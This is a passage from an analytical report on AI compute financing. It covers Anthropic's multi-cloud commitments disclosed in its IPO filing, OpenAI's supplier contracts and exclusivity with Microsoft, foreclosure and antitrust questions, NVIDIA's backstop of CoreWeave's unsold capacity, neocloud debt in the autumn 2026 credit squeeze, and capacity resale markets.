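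Anthropic's firmest commitments are minimum payments to three hyperscalers. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists at least $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by June 2033. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. It can leave any of the three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach, although it can also cancel tranches that Microsoft does not deliver.

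Spread evenly over their terms, these minimums come to about $34 billion a year. At the December rate, Anthropic's annual bill from SpaceX alone is slightly higher, and SpaceX is its largest current supplier by that measure. SpaceX is also one of the easiest suppliers for Anthropic to leave, because either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

Some of Anthropic's spending plans are less firm. It expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for more of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, between 2028 and 2031. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the amount depends on delivery, pricing and how the companies deploy the chips, and that Anthropic left it out of its table of contractual obligations. Because the minimum, the SpaceX ceiling and the TPU estimate are different kinds of number, their sum is not what Anthropic must pay.

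Anthropic also leases chips in data centres dedicated to its own use, a programme it calls Anthropic Direct. Its partners find the land and power and run the buildings. Rent under the five-year leases comes to $125.2 billion before interest, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Under this programme Anthropic secures the buildings early but waits to order chips until it is surer of its needs. Chips usually make up most of the cost of an AI data centre, so waiting reduces what it could lose on a bad forecast. It still has to find the chips later, at whatever they cost then.

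### When the bills arrive

About $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion is due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. If the $451.6 billion includes the first year, the other $380.9 billion falls in the following 39 months, an average of $117 billion a year. After 2030, the average drops to about $30 billion a year.

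Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate. Revenue would have to grow by about 70% just to equal the company's average annual compute bill for 2028 to 2030. It has been growing much faster than that, with third-quarter revenue 12 times higher than a year earlier. However, Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

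Anthropic has a large reserve against such a shock. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and in November it sold 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising another $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). On the schedule above, this money would cover its existing compute commitments for a little over two years, even if it had no revenue and no other expenses.

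Some of Anthropic's suppliers also offer to finance it. Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, will accept up to $42 billion of the rent in notes, which are promises to pay later. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic left $1 billion of rent unpaid for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion in financing and Amazon up to $15 billion. Together, the three facilities exceed Anthropic's compute bill for the next year.

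They would be less useful in a slump, though. Google can defer money tied to Anthropic's revenue targets, and Amazon provides its money in stages as the capacity under its agreements with Anthropic reaches certain milestones. Slow growth could cut off some of the financing when Anthropic most needed it.

### The $213.8 billion that may never be due

About $213.8 billion (24%) of the $895.4 billion in the first amendment is in arrangements that can still be terminated or that depend on a condition being met before they start. These conditions include the supplier securing "financing, facilities, or regulatory approvals" (quoted in Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Amended*, 2026). One contract, with the neocloud Lambda, includes $34.9 billion that depends on Lambda obtaining the lease on a facility. Nscale, another neocloud, has promised only to use its best efforts to raise the money it needs.

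If these conditions are not met, Anthropic does not have to pay and does not get the chips. Only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion is due by September 2027, so the uncertainty mostly concerns capacity for 2028 and beyond.

Subtracting the conditional part leaves $681.6 billion, but not all of that is firm. The conditional part cannot include the SpaceX payments that Anthropic could avoid by giving notice, because four months of those payments would exceed $4.3 billion. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), based on the site's own ledger of contracts, classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments as non-cancellable and another $218 billion as partly cancellable. AIStockWire leaves out some of what Anthropic counts, but its non-cancellable figure is closer to the firm total than the headline figure of $900.9 billion.

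### What short notice costs

Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its $9.9 billion compute and infrastructure expense. The amount is close to the $5.03 billion that SpaceX received from its largest customer. Anthropic does not name the supplier of this compute.

Anthropic's compute expense rose by 77% from the second quarter while revenue rose by 47%, so it spent 58 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue, up from 48. It went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to the short-term compute and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

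Anthropic has not published the premium it pays over multi-year contract prices. If the premium was only 13%, the same compute would have cost $4.43 billion under multi-year contracts, and Anthropic would have had no operating loss, with everything else unchanged. It still had reason to buy, since the alternative was to turn customers away or take chips from its researchers.

Anthropic could have taken capacity from its researchers, because research uses most of it. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. That is under $3 billion, or at most 18 cents per dollar of revenue. Most of the rest went to research and development. Epoch AI estimated an even split between the two uses for OpenAI in 2025.

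Anthropic can move many of these chips between research and serving customers, and its own software assigns work to different types of chip at different clouds. If sales fell, it could cut back on experiments, but under its minimum commitments that would leave chips idle without reducing the bill.

### OpenAI's contracts

OpenAI has not filed a public prospectus, so most of what outsiders know comes from its suppliers and announcements. According to Cape Fear Advisors' summary of press reports, OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 show costs of $34 billion. About half of that went to Microsoft, which was both its main supplier and one of its largest shareholders.

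AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion in signed contracts for OpenAI. Oracle accounts for about $300 billion and Microsoft for $250 billion. Amazon accounts for $138 billion, from a $38 billion contract in November 2025 and a $100 billion expansion in February 2026. CoreWeave's three contracts from 2025 are worth up to $22.4 billion. The remaining $20 billion matches the reported value of OpenAI's agreement with Cerebras, a maker of AI chips.

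| Buyer and supplier | Amount | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Google | at least $121.3 billion | Serious breach by Google |
| Anthropic and Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | Serious breach by Amazon |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | Serious breach or non-delivery by Microsoft |
| Anthropic and SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | 90 days' notice by either side from early 2027 |
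| Anthropic, further TPUs | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Delivery, deployment and price |
| OpenAI and Oracle | about $300 billion | Terms mostly not public |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | $250 billion | Terms mostly not public |
| OpenAI and Amazon | $138 billion | Terms mostly not public |
| OpenAI and CoreWeave | up to $22.4 billion | Take-or-pay, but detailed terms redacted |

OpenAI has kept adding suppliers. Dina (2026) reports in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* that TensorWave, a neocloud that uses AMD's chips, agreed in November 2026 to provide OpenAI with 457 megawatts of capacity over six years.

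Other well-known deals were not purchases of a fixed amount of capacity. In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced plans to deploy 10 gigawatts of NVIDIA systems, 6 gigawatts of AMD chips and 10 gigawatts of chips that it would design with Broadcom. At the earlier-quoted estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt from NVIDIA's chief executive, these 26 gigawatts would cost $1.3 trillion. That November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, nearly twice the value of the contracts AIStockWire could count a year later.

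The NVIDIA plan was a letter of intent for NVIDIA to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI built the capacity. It became a $30 billion purchase of shares in early 2026, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). OpenAI also raised the compute spending forecast it gave investors, from $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). These forecasts are spending plans, so OpenAI can revise them without breaking a contract.

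OpenAI has also changed its plans for Stargate, the programme of very large data centres it announced with Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank in January 2025. Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a planned expansion of the first site, in Abilene, Texas. Compute Forecast's *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts* later described a wider move away from Stargate and towards leasing from cloud companies. The Oracle contract appears to have survived. After raising $20 billion, Oracle said in November that the contract was fully funded and rejected reports to the contrary (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*).

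### Exclusivity and first refusal

Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider when it invested $1 billion in 2019, so OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to use other clouds. In January 2025, when OpenAI announced Stargate, the two companies replaced this exclusivity with a right of first refusal on new capacity. OpenAI could now seek capacity from other suppliers, but Microsoft had the first chance to provide it.

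A right of first refusal can discourage other bidders even when its holder never uses it. A rival cloud has to spend time and money designing an offer, knowing that Microsoft may take the business if the offer is attractive. If Microsoft declines, the rival may wonder whether it priced the work too low.

Microsoft gave up this right in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and agreed to buy the additional $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI could then sign with anyone for new capacity. But it had promised Microsoft about a third of the contract value that AIStockWire now counts, so other suppliers could compete only for the rest. A large minimum purchase can therefore have some of the effect of exclusivity, even when the buyer is free to use other suppliers.

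Microsoft kept a separate form of exclusivity over where customers could buy OpenAI's models. The October agreement required the API that gives other companies access to the models to run on Azure. In April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI relaxed that requirement too, so OpenAI may now offer its products through any cloud, although they normally have to appear on Azure first.

ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft over the old arrangement in October 2025, alleging that its exclusivity had kept OpenAI short of compute and so made ChatGPT more expensive. If they are right, exclusivity harmed OpenAI, which held the reservation, as well as its customers.

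Anthropic spreads its work over several clouds, so it does not depend on a single one, but its main suppliers are also its competitors. In its prospectus, as quoted by Forlini, Anthropic warns that these suppliers may "prioritize their own compute needs" and may "gain insight" into its business and its need for compute. Google can therefore learn about Anthropic's plans from the capacity it orders, years before the chips are in use. This gives Anthropic another reason to lease dedicated data centres from companies that do not develop models.

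### Do reservations shut others out?

Critics of these contracts worry about foreclosure, which in competition law means denying rivals access to something they need. They argue that if a few developers reserve most of the chips, data centres and electricity for years ahead, a new developer cannot train a competitive model, however good its ideas are. Whether this is happening depends partly on how much of the world's compute those developers hold.

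*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) provides an earlier baseline, with data on 500 AI supercomputers, the largest of which was xAI's Colossus. Companies' share of the total computing performance in the data rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The United States had about 75% of the total and China 15%. The data covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's capacity and recorded who owned each machine.

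Epoch AI's newer figures, described in the first section, cover many more chips and separate owners from users. Epoch AI put the world's total AI compute at more than 15 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025. OpenAI's 1.7 million would then be at most 11% of the total, and Anthropic's 1.2 million at most 8%. Together, the two labs used less than a fifth of the total, while the five largest hyperscalers owned 71%.

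The labs probably had a higher share of large, modern clusters than of the world's total compute, because the total includes older and scattered chips that are of little use for frontier-scale training. Their share has probably risen since. Even so, at the end of 2025 the hyperscalers had most of the world's compute to use themselves or rent to others.

Contracts for future capacity look far more concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89% of the $1.57 trillion in AIStockWire's ledger, and the next largest buyers, Microsoft and Meta, have less than 5% each. But these figures overstate the labs' share of future compute, because Google and Amazon build most of their own capacity and need few such contracts. Many smaller rentals also never become public, and even large ones can be hard to find. Cape Fear Advisors identify 18 relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors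 and hosts, and in only four do both sides name each other in their filings. Anthropic's prospectus does not list its commitment of about $11.6 billion to Akamai under Akamai's name.

Amazon's contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI total $248 billion, and its cloud arm had a backlog of about $578 billion at the end of September. If the backlog includes the full value of these contracts, the two labs account for up to 43% of it. The rest comes from Amazon's other cloud customers, who also buy ordinary computing and storage.

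Prices offer some evidence that reservations affect other buyers. SpaceX charged small tenants a premium, which may have arisen because large tenants had already taken most of the chips. But large customers also get discounts in many markets where supply is not short. SpaceX dropped the premium in November, so the small tenants' disadvantage was not permanent.

New developers can also obtain large leases if they have the money. Reflection AI, a newcomer, has a lease from SpaceX at $1.8 billion a year. That price excludes universities and small start-ups whether or not Anthropic has a reservation.

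### What the competition authorities found

In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had received shares in the labs, rights to part of their revenue, and some control or exclusivity rights. The agreements also required the labs to spend much of the invested money on their partners' cloud services.

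FTC staff said the partnerships could affect competition by making it harder for other developers to get compute and skilled engineers, raising the cost of moving to another cloud, or giving the cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors could not get. The staff did not conclude that any of the companies had broken the law.

Some of the agreements have since changed in ways that address these concerns. OpenAI and Anthropic both have several large suppliers, and Microsoft is no longer OpenAI's exclusive compute provider. But more money now flows from cloud companies to labs and back. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026) reports that when Anthropic went public, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, NVIDIA and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC agreed to buy another $26 billion of its shares, subject to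 conditions. Most of these companies supply chips, components or computing capacity to the industry.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that it could not investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft did not control OpenAI's commercial policy. The authority took into account that OpenAI had become less reliant on Microsoft for compute. Because the decision was based on control, it did not settle whether the partnership harmed other developers.

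### Contracts that pay for new capacity

The main reply to the foreclosure argument is that the reserved capacity would often not exist without the reservation. A company that wants to build a data centre has to borrow billions of dollars before it earns anything, and lenders are more willing to lend if a customer has promised to pay for years. Cape Fear Advisors describe one company, set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, with about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Without Anthropic's lease, the company would have no income to repay its lenders.

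Some suppliers, such as Nscale and Lambda, are still far from having the money or the buildings. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that if its suppliers can't get financing, capacity may arrive late, cost more or never arrive. Elon Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost stopped financing companies that depend entirely on AI data centres. He has an interest in saying so, because SpaceX competes with these companies for tenants. If he is right, they need firm contracts even more.

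The reply is weaker for the hyperscalers, which can pay for much of their construction from other income. Similarly, in EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026), the Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler sees little near-term contract risk for large clouds and more for companies that focus on compute, which rely on expensive financing and continued demand for leased capacity. Amazon would probably have built many data centres without Anthropic's $110 billion, but it might have installed fewer of its own Trainium chips, which need a large customer willing to adapt its software to them.

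A financed data centre also adds to the world's compute only if manufacturers can make more chips. When factories are producing all they can, a contract that pays for 100,000 GPUs in Kentucky mostly diverts them from another buyer. Over several years, though, such contracts encourage manufacturers to expand, so reservations can make compute scarcer for other developers in 2026 and more plentiful in 2029.

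The need for finance does not justify every contract term. A lender wants to know that the tenant will pay for the building, which is a reason for long contracts and minimum payments. It gains much less from a clause that stops the tenant from using other suppliers or gives one supplier the first chance at all the tenant's future business. Those clauses mainly protect the supplier from competitors, and Microsoft gave them up in 2025.

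Other developers may get little direct use out of the new capacity for years. A five-year lease gives Anthropic control of the chips until newer generations have overtaken them. Others can rent the chips earlier only if Anthropic's contract allows it to release or sublease them and Anthropic chooses to.

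## Nvidia's promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity

The neocloud CoreWeave expects to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on capital equipment in 2026, almost three times its expected revenue, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). It borrows most of the difference, partly against its customers' contracts. In September 2025, NVIDIA promised to rent any computing capacity CoreWeave could not sell to other customers. NVIDIA already supplied CoreWeave's GPUs and owned some of its shares.

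### How a contract pays for a cluster

CoreWeave usually first signs a large customer to a take-or-pay contract. It then puts the contract and the GPUs into a subsidiary, which borrows to pay for the equipment. The customer's rent goes into the subsidiary's account, and the lender takes its payment before CoreWeave gets anything.

*CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares seven of these loans. They cover 60% to 90% of the cost of the equipment, at interest rates 2.25 to 13 percentage points above a benchmark for dollar loans. Loans have better terms when the customers are rated investment grade, meaning that rating agencies consider them unlikely to default. One loan covers 90% of the cost for one class of contract, reportedly Microsoft's, and 75% for another, reportedly OpenAI's (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

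Suppose, for illustration, that a neocloud wants to buy 20,000 GPUs and their networking for $1 billion. At $3 per GPU-hour, they bring in about $525 million a year. Power, buildings and staff cost $175 million, which leaves $350 million. The lender wants this cash to be at least 1.4 times the loan payments, a ratio that two of CoreWeave's loans use, so the neocloud can pay at most $250 million a year. If the lender counts only the rent that the customer has promised, the largest loan is

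$250 million × (1 − (1 + *i*)^−*n*) / *i*

where *i* is the interest rate and *n* is the length of the contract in years. The lender also caps the loan at 90% of the equipment's cost for an investment-grade customer and 60% for an unrated start-up.

| Customer and contract | Interest rate | Loan the rent supports | Lender's cap | Neocloud's own share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment grade, 5 years | 7% | $1,025 million | $900 million | $100 million |
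| Investment grade, 3 years | 7% | $656 million | $900 million | $344 million |
| Start-up, 5 years | 15% | $838 million | $600 million | $400 million |
| Start-up, 3 years | 15% | $571 million | $600 million | $429 million |

A neocloud with $150 million to invest could build this cluster only for the investment-grade customer on a five-year contract. The start-up could not get the same GPUs, even if it agreed to the same rent and never missed a payment.

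Borrowing this much makes a good contract very profitable. Payments on the $900 million loan come to about $220 million a year, so the neocloud keeps $130 million a year on an investment of $100 million. But if the customer fails and the chips then rent for $2 an hour, the cash left after running costs falls by half, to $175 million, and the neocloud can't make the loan payments.

The customer's duty to pay also depends on CoreWeave delivering the capacity. In 2025, a developer fell behind schedule on a data centre for CoreWeave. The affected customer agreed to later delivery and a later end date, so CoreWeave kept the full value of the contract (Fortune, November 2025).

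### The order of September 2025

CoreWeave disclosed NVIDIA's order in an SEC filing on 15 September 2025. The order is initially worth $6.3 billion and requires NVIDIA to buy any unsold capacity through 13 April 2032, according to Particle.news' summary of the filing, *CoreWeave Rallies on $6.3 Billion Nvidia Backstop for Unsold Cloud Capacity*. The two companies signed the order on 9 September as an addition to an April 2023 agreement.

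Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) reports that NVIDIA said the agreement guarantees computing capacity will be in place when needed. But NVIDIA has a claim only to the chips that CoreWeave's other customers leave, so the order works more like insurance for CoreWeave than a reservation for NVIDIA. It gives CoreWeave the right to hand chips over to NVIDIA, unlike the right SpaceX negotiated to take chips back from its tenants.

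In the example above, the neocloud with the $900 million loan has to rent out about 75% of its GPU-hours at $3 to cover its costs and loan payments. If it rents out only 60%, it falls $80 million short over a year. If NVIDIA takes the other 40% at $2 an hour, NVIDIA pays $140 million and the neocloud has $60 million to spare. NVIDIA is then paying for idle chips, unless it has work for them.

The price in such a promise strongly affects how much a lender can lend against it. A five-year promise from NVIDIA to rent the whole example cluster at $2 an hour would support a loan of about $510 million, half the loan it would support at $3, because the running costs are the same at either price.

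Nvidia's order with CoreWeave is modest. Spread evenly to April 2032, $6.3 billion is about $950 million a year. That was nearly a fifth of the revenue CoreWeave expected for 2025, but only about 6.5% of its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. CoreWeave also does not treat all such promises as certain income. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026) explains that the company adjusts its contracted revenue for an estimate of committed capacity that it has the right to resell, a description that fits the Nvidia order.

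The promise could also have helped smaller customers. With NVIDIA as a buyer of last resort, CoreWeave could risk keeping some chips for tenants who want them for only a few weeks. There was little sign of this in the first quarter of 2026, when committed contracts brought in 98% of CoreWeave's revenue, the same share as a year earlier, before NVIDIA made its promise.

### What NVIDIA could end up holding

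At $3 per GPU-hour, $6.3 billion buys 2.1 billion GPU-hours, or about 36,000 GPUs for the whole period. Under the assumptions used earlier, that many H100s in a single cluster could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 80 days. The unsold capacity would probably be less useful than that, because customers are likely to reject the oldest chips first and CoreWeave's chips are spread over dozens of sites.

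NVIDIA has uses for spare chips. It develops its own open models, including the Nemotron family, and software for self-driving cars. Because it would receive the most capacity when demand was weakest, a slump could leave it with more compute for research while other developers were cutting back.

So far it has probably received little or none under the order. In August 2026, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said the company's capacity was "sold out" (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*).

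### Leasebacks and guarantees

NVIDIA had rented its own chips back from neoclouds before. Under a deal known as Project Osprey, it agreed to pay CoreWeave $1.3 billion to use GPUs it had sold to the company. According to Parekh, NVIDIA was CoreWeave's second-largest customer around the time CoreWeave went public in March 2025. The Information reported in September 2025 that NVIDIA would also rent about 18,000 GPUs from Lambda for $1.5 billion. $1.3 billion of that was for 10,000 GPUs over four years, or about $3.70 per GPU-hour.

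In a leaseback, Nvidia is an ordinary tenant. It pays to rent the chips and can use them even if someone else would pay more. Lambda gains a customer with excellent credit, but other developers cannot rent those GPUs during the lease.

In mid-2026, NVIDIA began offering selected neoclouds an arrangement closer to CoreWeave's order. NVIDIA commits to rent capacity, typically for six years, but the neocloud can stop supplying it at any time and sell to a customer who pays more. In its quarterly report to July 2026, NVIDIA valued these commitments at $36 billion and said that they shrink as other customers use the capacity. NVIDIA also receives a share of the neocloud's revenue from those customers if certain conditions are met. In effect, NVIDIA has the lowest priority among the neocloud's customers, and the revenue share compensates it for this.

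Nvidia also guarantees leases on data centres. If certain neoclouds default, it will pay their landlords up to $3.5 billion. In August 2026, it added a guarantee of up to $105 billion for OpenAI's leases on a campus that SB Energy is developing in Ohio. This guarantee covers defined parts of OpenAI's rent and power bills over 20-year leases, and ends early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating. In exchange, the campus will host only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions.

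| NVIDIA's promise | Amount | Who can use the chips | What NVIDIA gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaseback from Lambda | $1.5 billion | NVIDIA | Use of the chips |
| CoreWeave order, 2025 | $6.3 billion initially | Other customers first, then NVIDIA | Any unsold capacity |
| Agreements with neoclouds, 2026 | $36 billion | Other customers if they pay more, otherwise NVIDIA | Unsold capacity and sometimes a share of revenue |
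| Lease guarantee for OpenAI | up to $105 billion | OpenAI | A site almost exclusively for its hardware |

The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares NVIDIA's role to that of a central bank. The total in the title is $164.5 billion in guarantees and commitments, plus more than $7 billion in shares. The $164.5 billion equals the sum of four items in NVIDIA's July accounts: the $36 billion of agreements, the two sets of guarantees, and $20 billion of leases that NVIDIA expects to pass on to other companies. Almost two thirds of it therefore supports OpenAI, which is a neocloud's customer rather than a neocloud.

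The CoreWeave order predates the 2026 agreements, so it is probably not in that total. It may belong to a separate group of cloud contracts, which NVIDIA says support its own research. Those contracts rose from $12.6 billion to $26.0 billion in the quarter when NVIDIA signed the order, according to results reproduced by Boardroom Alpha.

### Is the demand circular?

Critics argue that NVIDIA is partly paying for its own sales. Its promise to rent GPUs back from a neocloud helps the neocloud borrow the money to buy them, and NVIDIA records the sale as revenue. Sales then look healthy even if there are too few real users. The equipment makers Lucent and Nortel did something similar in the late 1990s when they lent money to new telephone companies, and they lost heavily when many of those customers failed.

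NVIDIA's rental promises are too small to explain much of its current revenue. The agreements total $36 billion and peak at $8 billion in a single year, while neoclouds and other customers outside the hyperscalers bought $40.3 billion of data-centre products from NVIDIA in the July quarter alone. But a promise can lead to purchases much larger than the payments NVIDIA expects to make. In June, NVIDIA agreed to help Firmus, an Australian neocloud, buy an estimated $15 billion of equipment. Firmus might not have found lenders without that support.

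CoreWeave's accounts also suggest that most of its demand comes from customers other than Nvidia. Its largest customer, which the filing does not name, provided 45% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and the next largest, also unnamed, provided 20%. Even if Nvidia was the customer with 20%, it would have paid CoreWeave about $416 million that quarter. Nvidia's $6.3 billion order is less than 5% of the $132.5 billion of contracted revenue that CoreWeave reported in November.

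NVIDIA's investments strengthen the case for circularity. The company spent $42.4 billion on shares in the six months to July, equal to 24% of its revenue in that period. Not all of that went to its customers, but its holdings include OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent large amounts of NVIDIA hardware. NVIDIA's money can therefore help OpenAI pay CoreWeave, even if the contract between those two companies looks independent of NVIDIA.

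The greater danger for NVIDIA is that its promises would fall due when its own sales were falling. If demand for AI dropped, neoclouds would have more unsold capacity to hand over to NVIDIA and would buy fewer new chips. Colette Kress, NVIDIA's finance chief, told analysts in August that the "risk is limited" because NVIDIA could move its chips to other customers and the commitments would not all come due together. Moving the chips would work if one neocloud failed, but not in a general slump, when few other customers would want them. The timing is more reassuring, because payments on the Ohio campus cannot begin until its leases do, and NVIDIA expects the first phase in its fiscal year 2029. Its net profit in the October 2026 quarter alone was $64.9 billion.

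### Which neoclouds get help

Defenders see the promises as ordinary support for businesses that compete with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those three companies do not need such support and are developing chips to replace some of NVIDIA's, so NVIDIA has a commercial reason to keep other buyers in the market. Having more buyers also gives developers more companies to rent from. Particle.news reports that Barclays saw the CoreWeave order partly as a way for NVIDIA to depend less on its largest customers.

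CoreWeave is a less convincing rival to the hyperscalers than this suggests, because they are also its customers. It reportedly borrows against contracts with Microsoft and Meta as well as OpenAI. When Microsoft rents a CoreWeave cluster for years, CoreWeave owns the chips, but Microsoft decides how to use them.

CoreWeave has become less dependent on large customers. A single customer provided 72% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 45% a year later. Still, losing a customer that size would cost CoreWeave about $3.7 billion a year at the 2026 rate. If NVIDIA bought all the abandoned capacity at the same price and $6.3 billion was the limit, its order would last about 20 months. That would give CoreWeave time to look for new customers, but it would not be enough to cover a long slump.

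NVIDIA chooses which neoclouds receive this protection and whose orders to fill when chips are short. In its July report, it acknowledges supply constraints on its newest systems. A neocloud that bought a competitor's chips could reasonably worry about losing NVIDIA's financial support and its own place in the queue, even if NVIDIA never made a threat. The exclusivity in Ohio is a more concrete barrier, largely shutting other chipmakers out of a site with 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment.

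This power has limits. TensorWave won its contract with OpenAI using AMD's chips. Firmus had NVIDIA's support and still withdrew its IPO in October 2026 after seeking $5 billion from investors. Parekh cites a report that NVIDIA was then discussing investing hundreds of millions of dollars more in Firmus.

### The credit squeeze of autumn 2026

In mid-October, CoreWeave's bonds fell to distressed levels, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026). Yields on some passed 15%, and shares in CoreWeave and two other neoclouds, Nebius and IREN, lost 15% to 20% in a week. Lambda withdrew or postponed its plans to go public. Nebius took a 364-day bridge loan from Citi, according to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026), so it will soon have to find longer-term financing.

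CoreWeave had plenty of customers at the time. Its third-quarter revenue rose 168% from a year earlier, to $3.66 billion, but the company spent $846 million of that on net interest and lost $709 million. An analyst quoted in Dina's *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (2026) calls CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business".

The problem was mainly the parent company's debt. CoreWeave's total debt rose by $25.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The subsidiaries that hold customer contracts took on about $8 billion of this, and the other $17.9 billion was owed by the parent or to equipment suppliers. Rent from each cluster repays that cluster's loan first, so the parent's bondholders depend on what is left over and on CoreWeave's ability to keep raising money. CoreWeave must repay almost $11 billion of principal in 2027, and Cape Fear Advisors calculates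 that 43% to 62% of this falls outside the customer-backed loans.

NVIDIA's 2025 order protects CoreWeave against idle chips. In autumn 2026 the chips were in use, but investors doubted whether the rent would cover CoreWeave's debt, and the order does little to address that concern. NVIDIA had helped more directly earlier that year by buying $2 billion of new CoreWeave shares. In October, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said CoreWeave would not need another backstop.

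Lenders still financed neoclouds but had become more selective. The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026) relays a Reuters report that banks were tightening terms even where a hyperscaler guaranteed repayment. Yet in November, CoreWeave was arranging a loan of about $4.5 billion, reportedly backed by a contract with Meta, at a yield of 7% to 7.5%. It expected the loan to cover more than 90% of the equipment's cost. Investors were thus asking for twice as much interest on CoreWeave's own bonds as on a loan tied to Meta's rent. Futures on GPU prices might eventually let lenders insure against falling rents, but in 2026 they still relied mainly on the customer's credit.

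NVIDIA also became more selective. Huang left the company before its November results, and Kress, now interim chief executive, told analysts that NVIDIA was taking "a very strong look" at which companies to help. She also said the Ohio guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). Kress described this condition as a clarification of existing terms, but it means lenders cannot rely on NVIDIA if the project stalls before then. As of 25 October, NVIDIA had paid nothing under its guarantees, and their combined cap had risen to $118 billion, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports. Since the OpenAI guarantee was still capped at $105 billion, guarantees for other companies had grown from $3.5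 billion to about $13 billion in three months, even as credit tightened.

A neocloud can expand without NVIDIA's support when banks lend freely, but when credit is tight, NVIDIA's decision on whether to support it can determine whether it gets built at all. For example, NVIDIA's treatment of Lambda could affect whether Anthropic receives the conditional capacity it has reserved from Lambda.

CoreWeave also raises money from its customers. It says it will not issue new unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027 at current yields, and it expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits in the three months after its November results. Customers had paid something in advance on 70% of its deals in 2026, in some cases the full value of the contract. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes customers as CoreWeave's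 key lender. Unlike Meta, a start-up that rents GPUs because it can't afford to buy them usually can't pay for years of computing in advance.

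## Reselling unused capacity: Meta, AI start-ups and the San Francisco Compute market

A start-up that manages to rent a large cluster may later need only part of it. It still owes the rent, so it has good reason to find another user for the spare chips. Meta, which builds data centres for its own models, may have the same problem on a much larger scale. San Francisco Compute (SF Compute), a small cloud company, runs a market where customers can sell back the hours they have reserved.

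The prospect of resale also affects how much a company buys in the first place. Suppose a GPU costs *c* an hour, is worth *v* an hour when the company needs it, and resells for *s* an hour when it doesn't. Buying the *k*-th GPU pays off if

P(own need ≥ *k*) × *v* + P(own need < *k*) × *s* > *c*

which simplifies to P(own need ≥ *k*) > (*c* − *s*) / (*v* − *s*).

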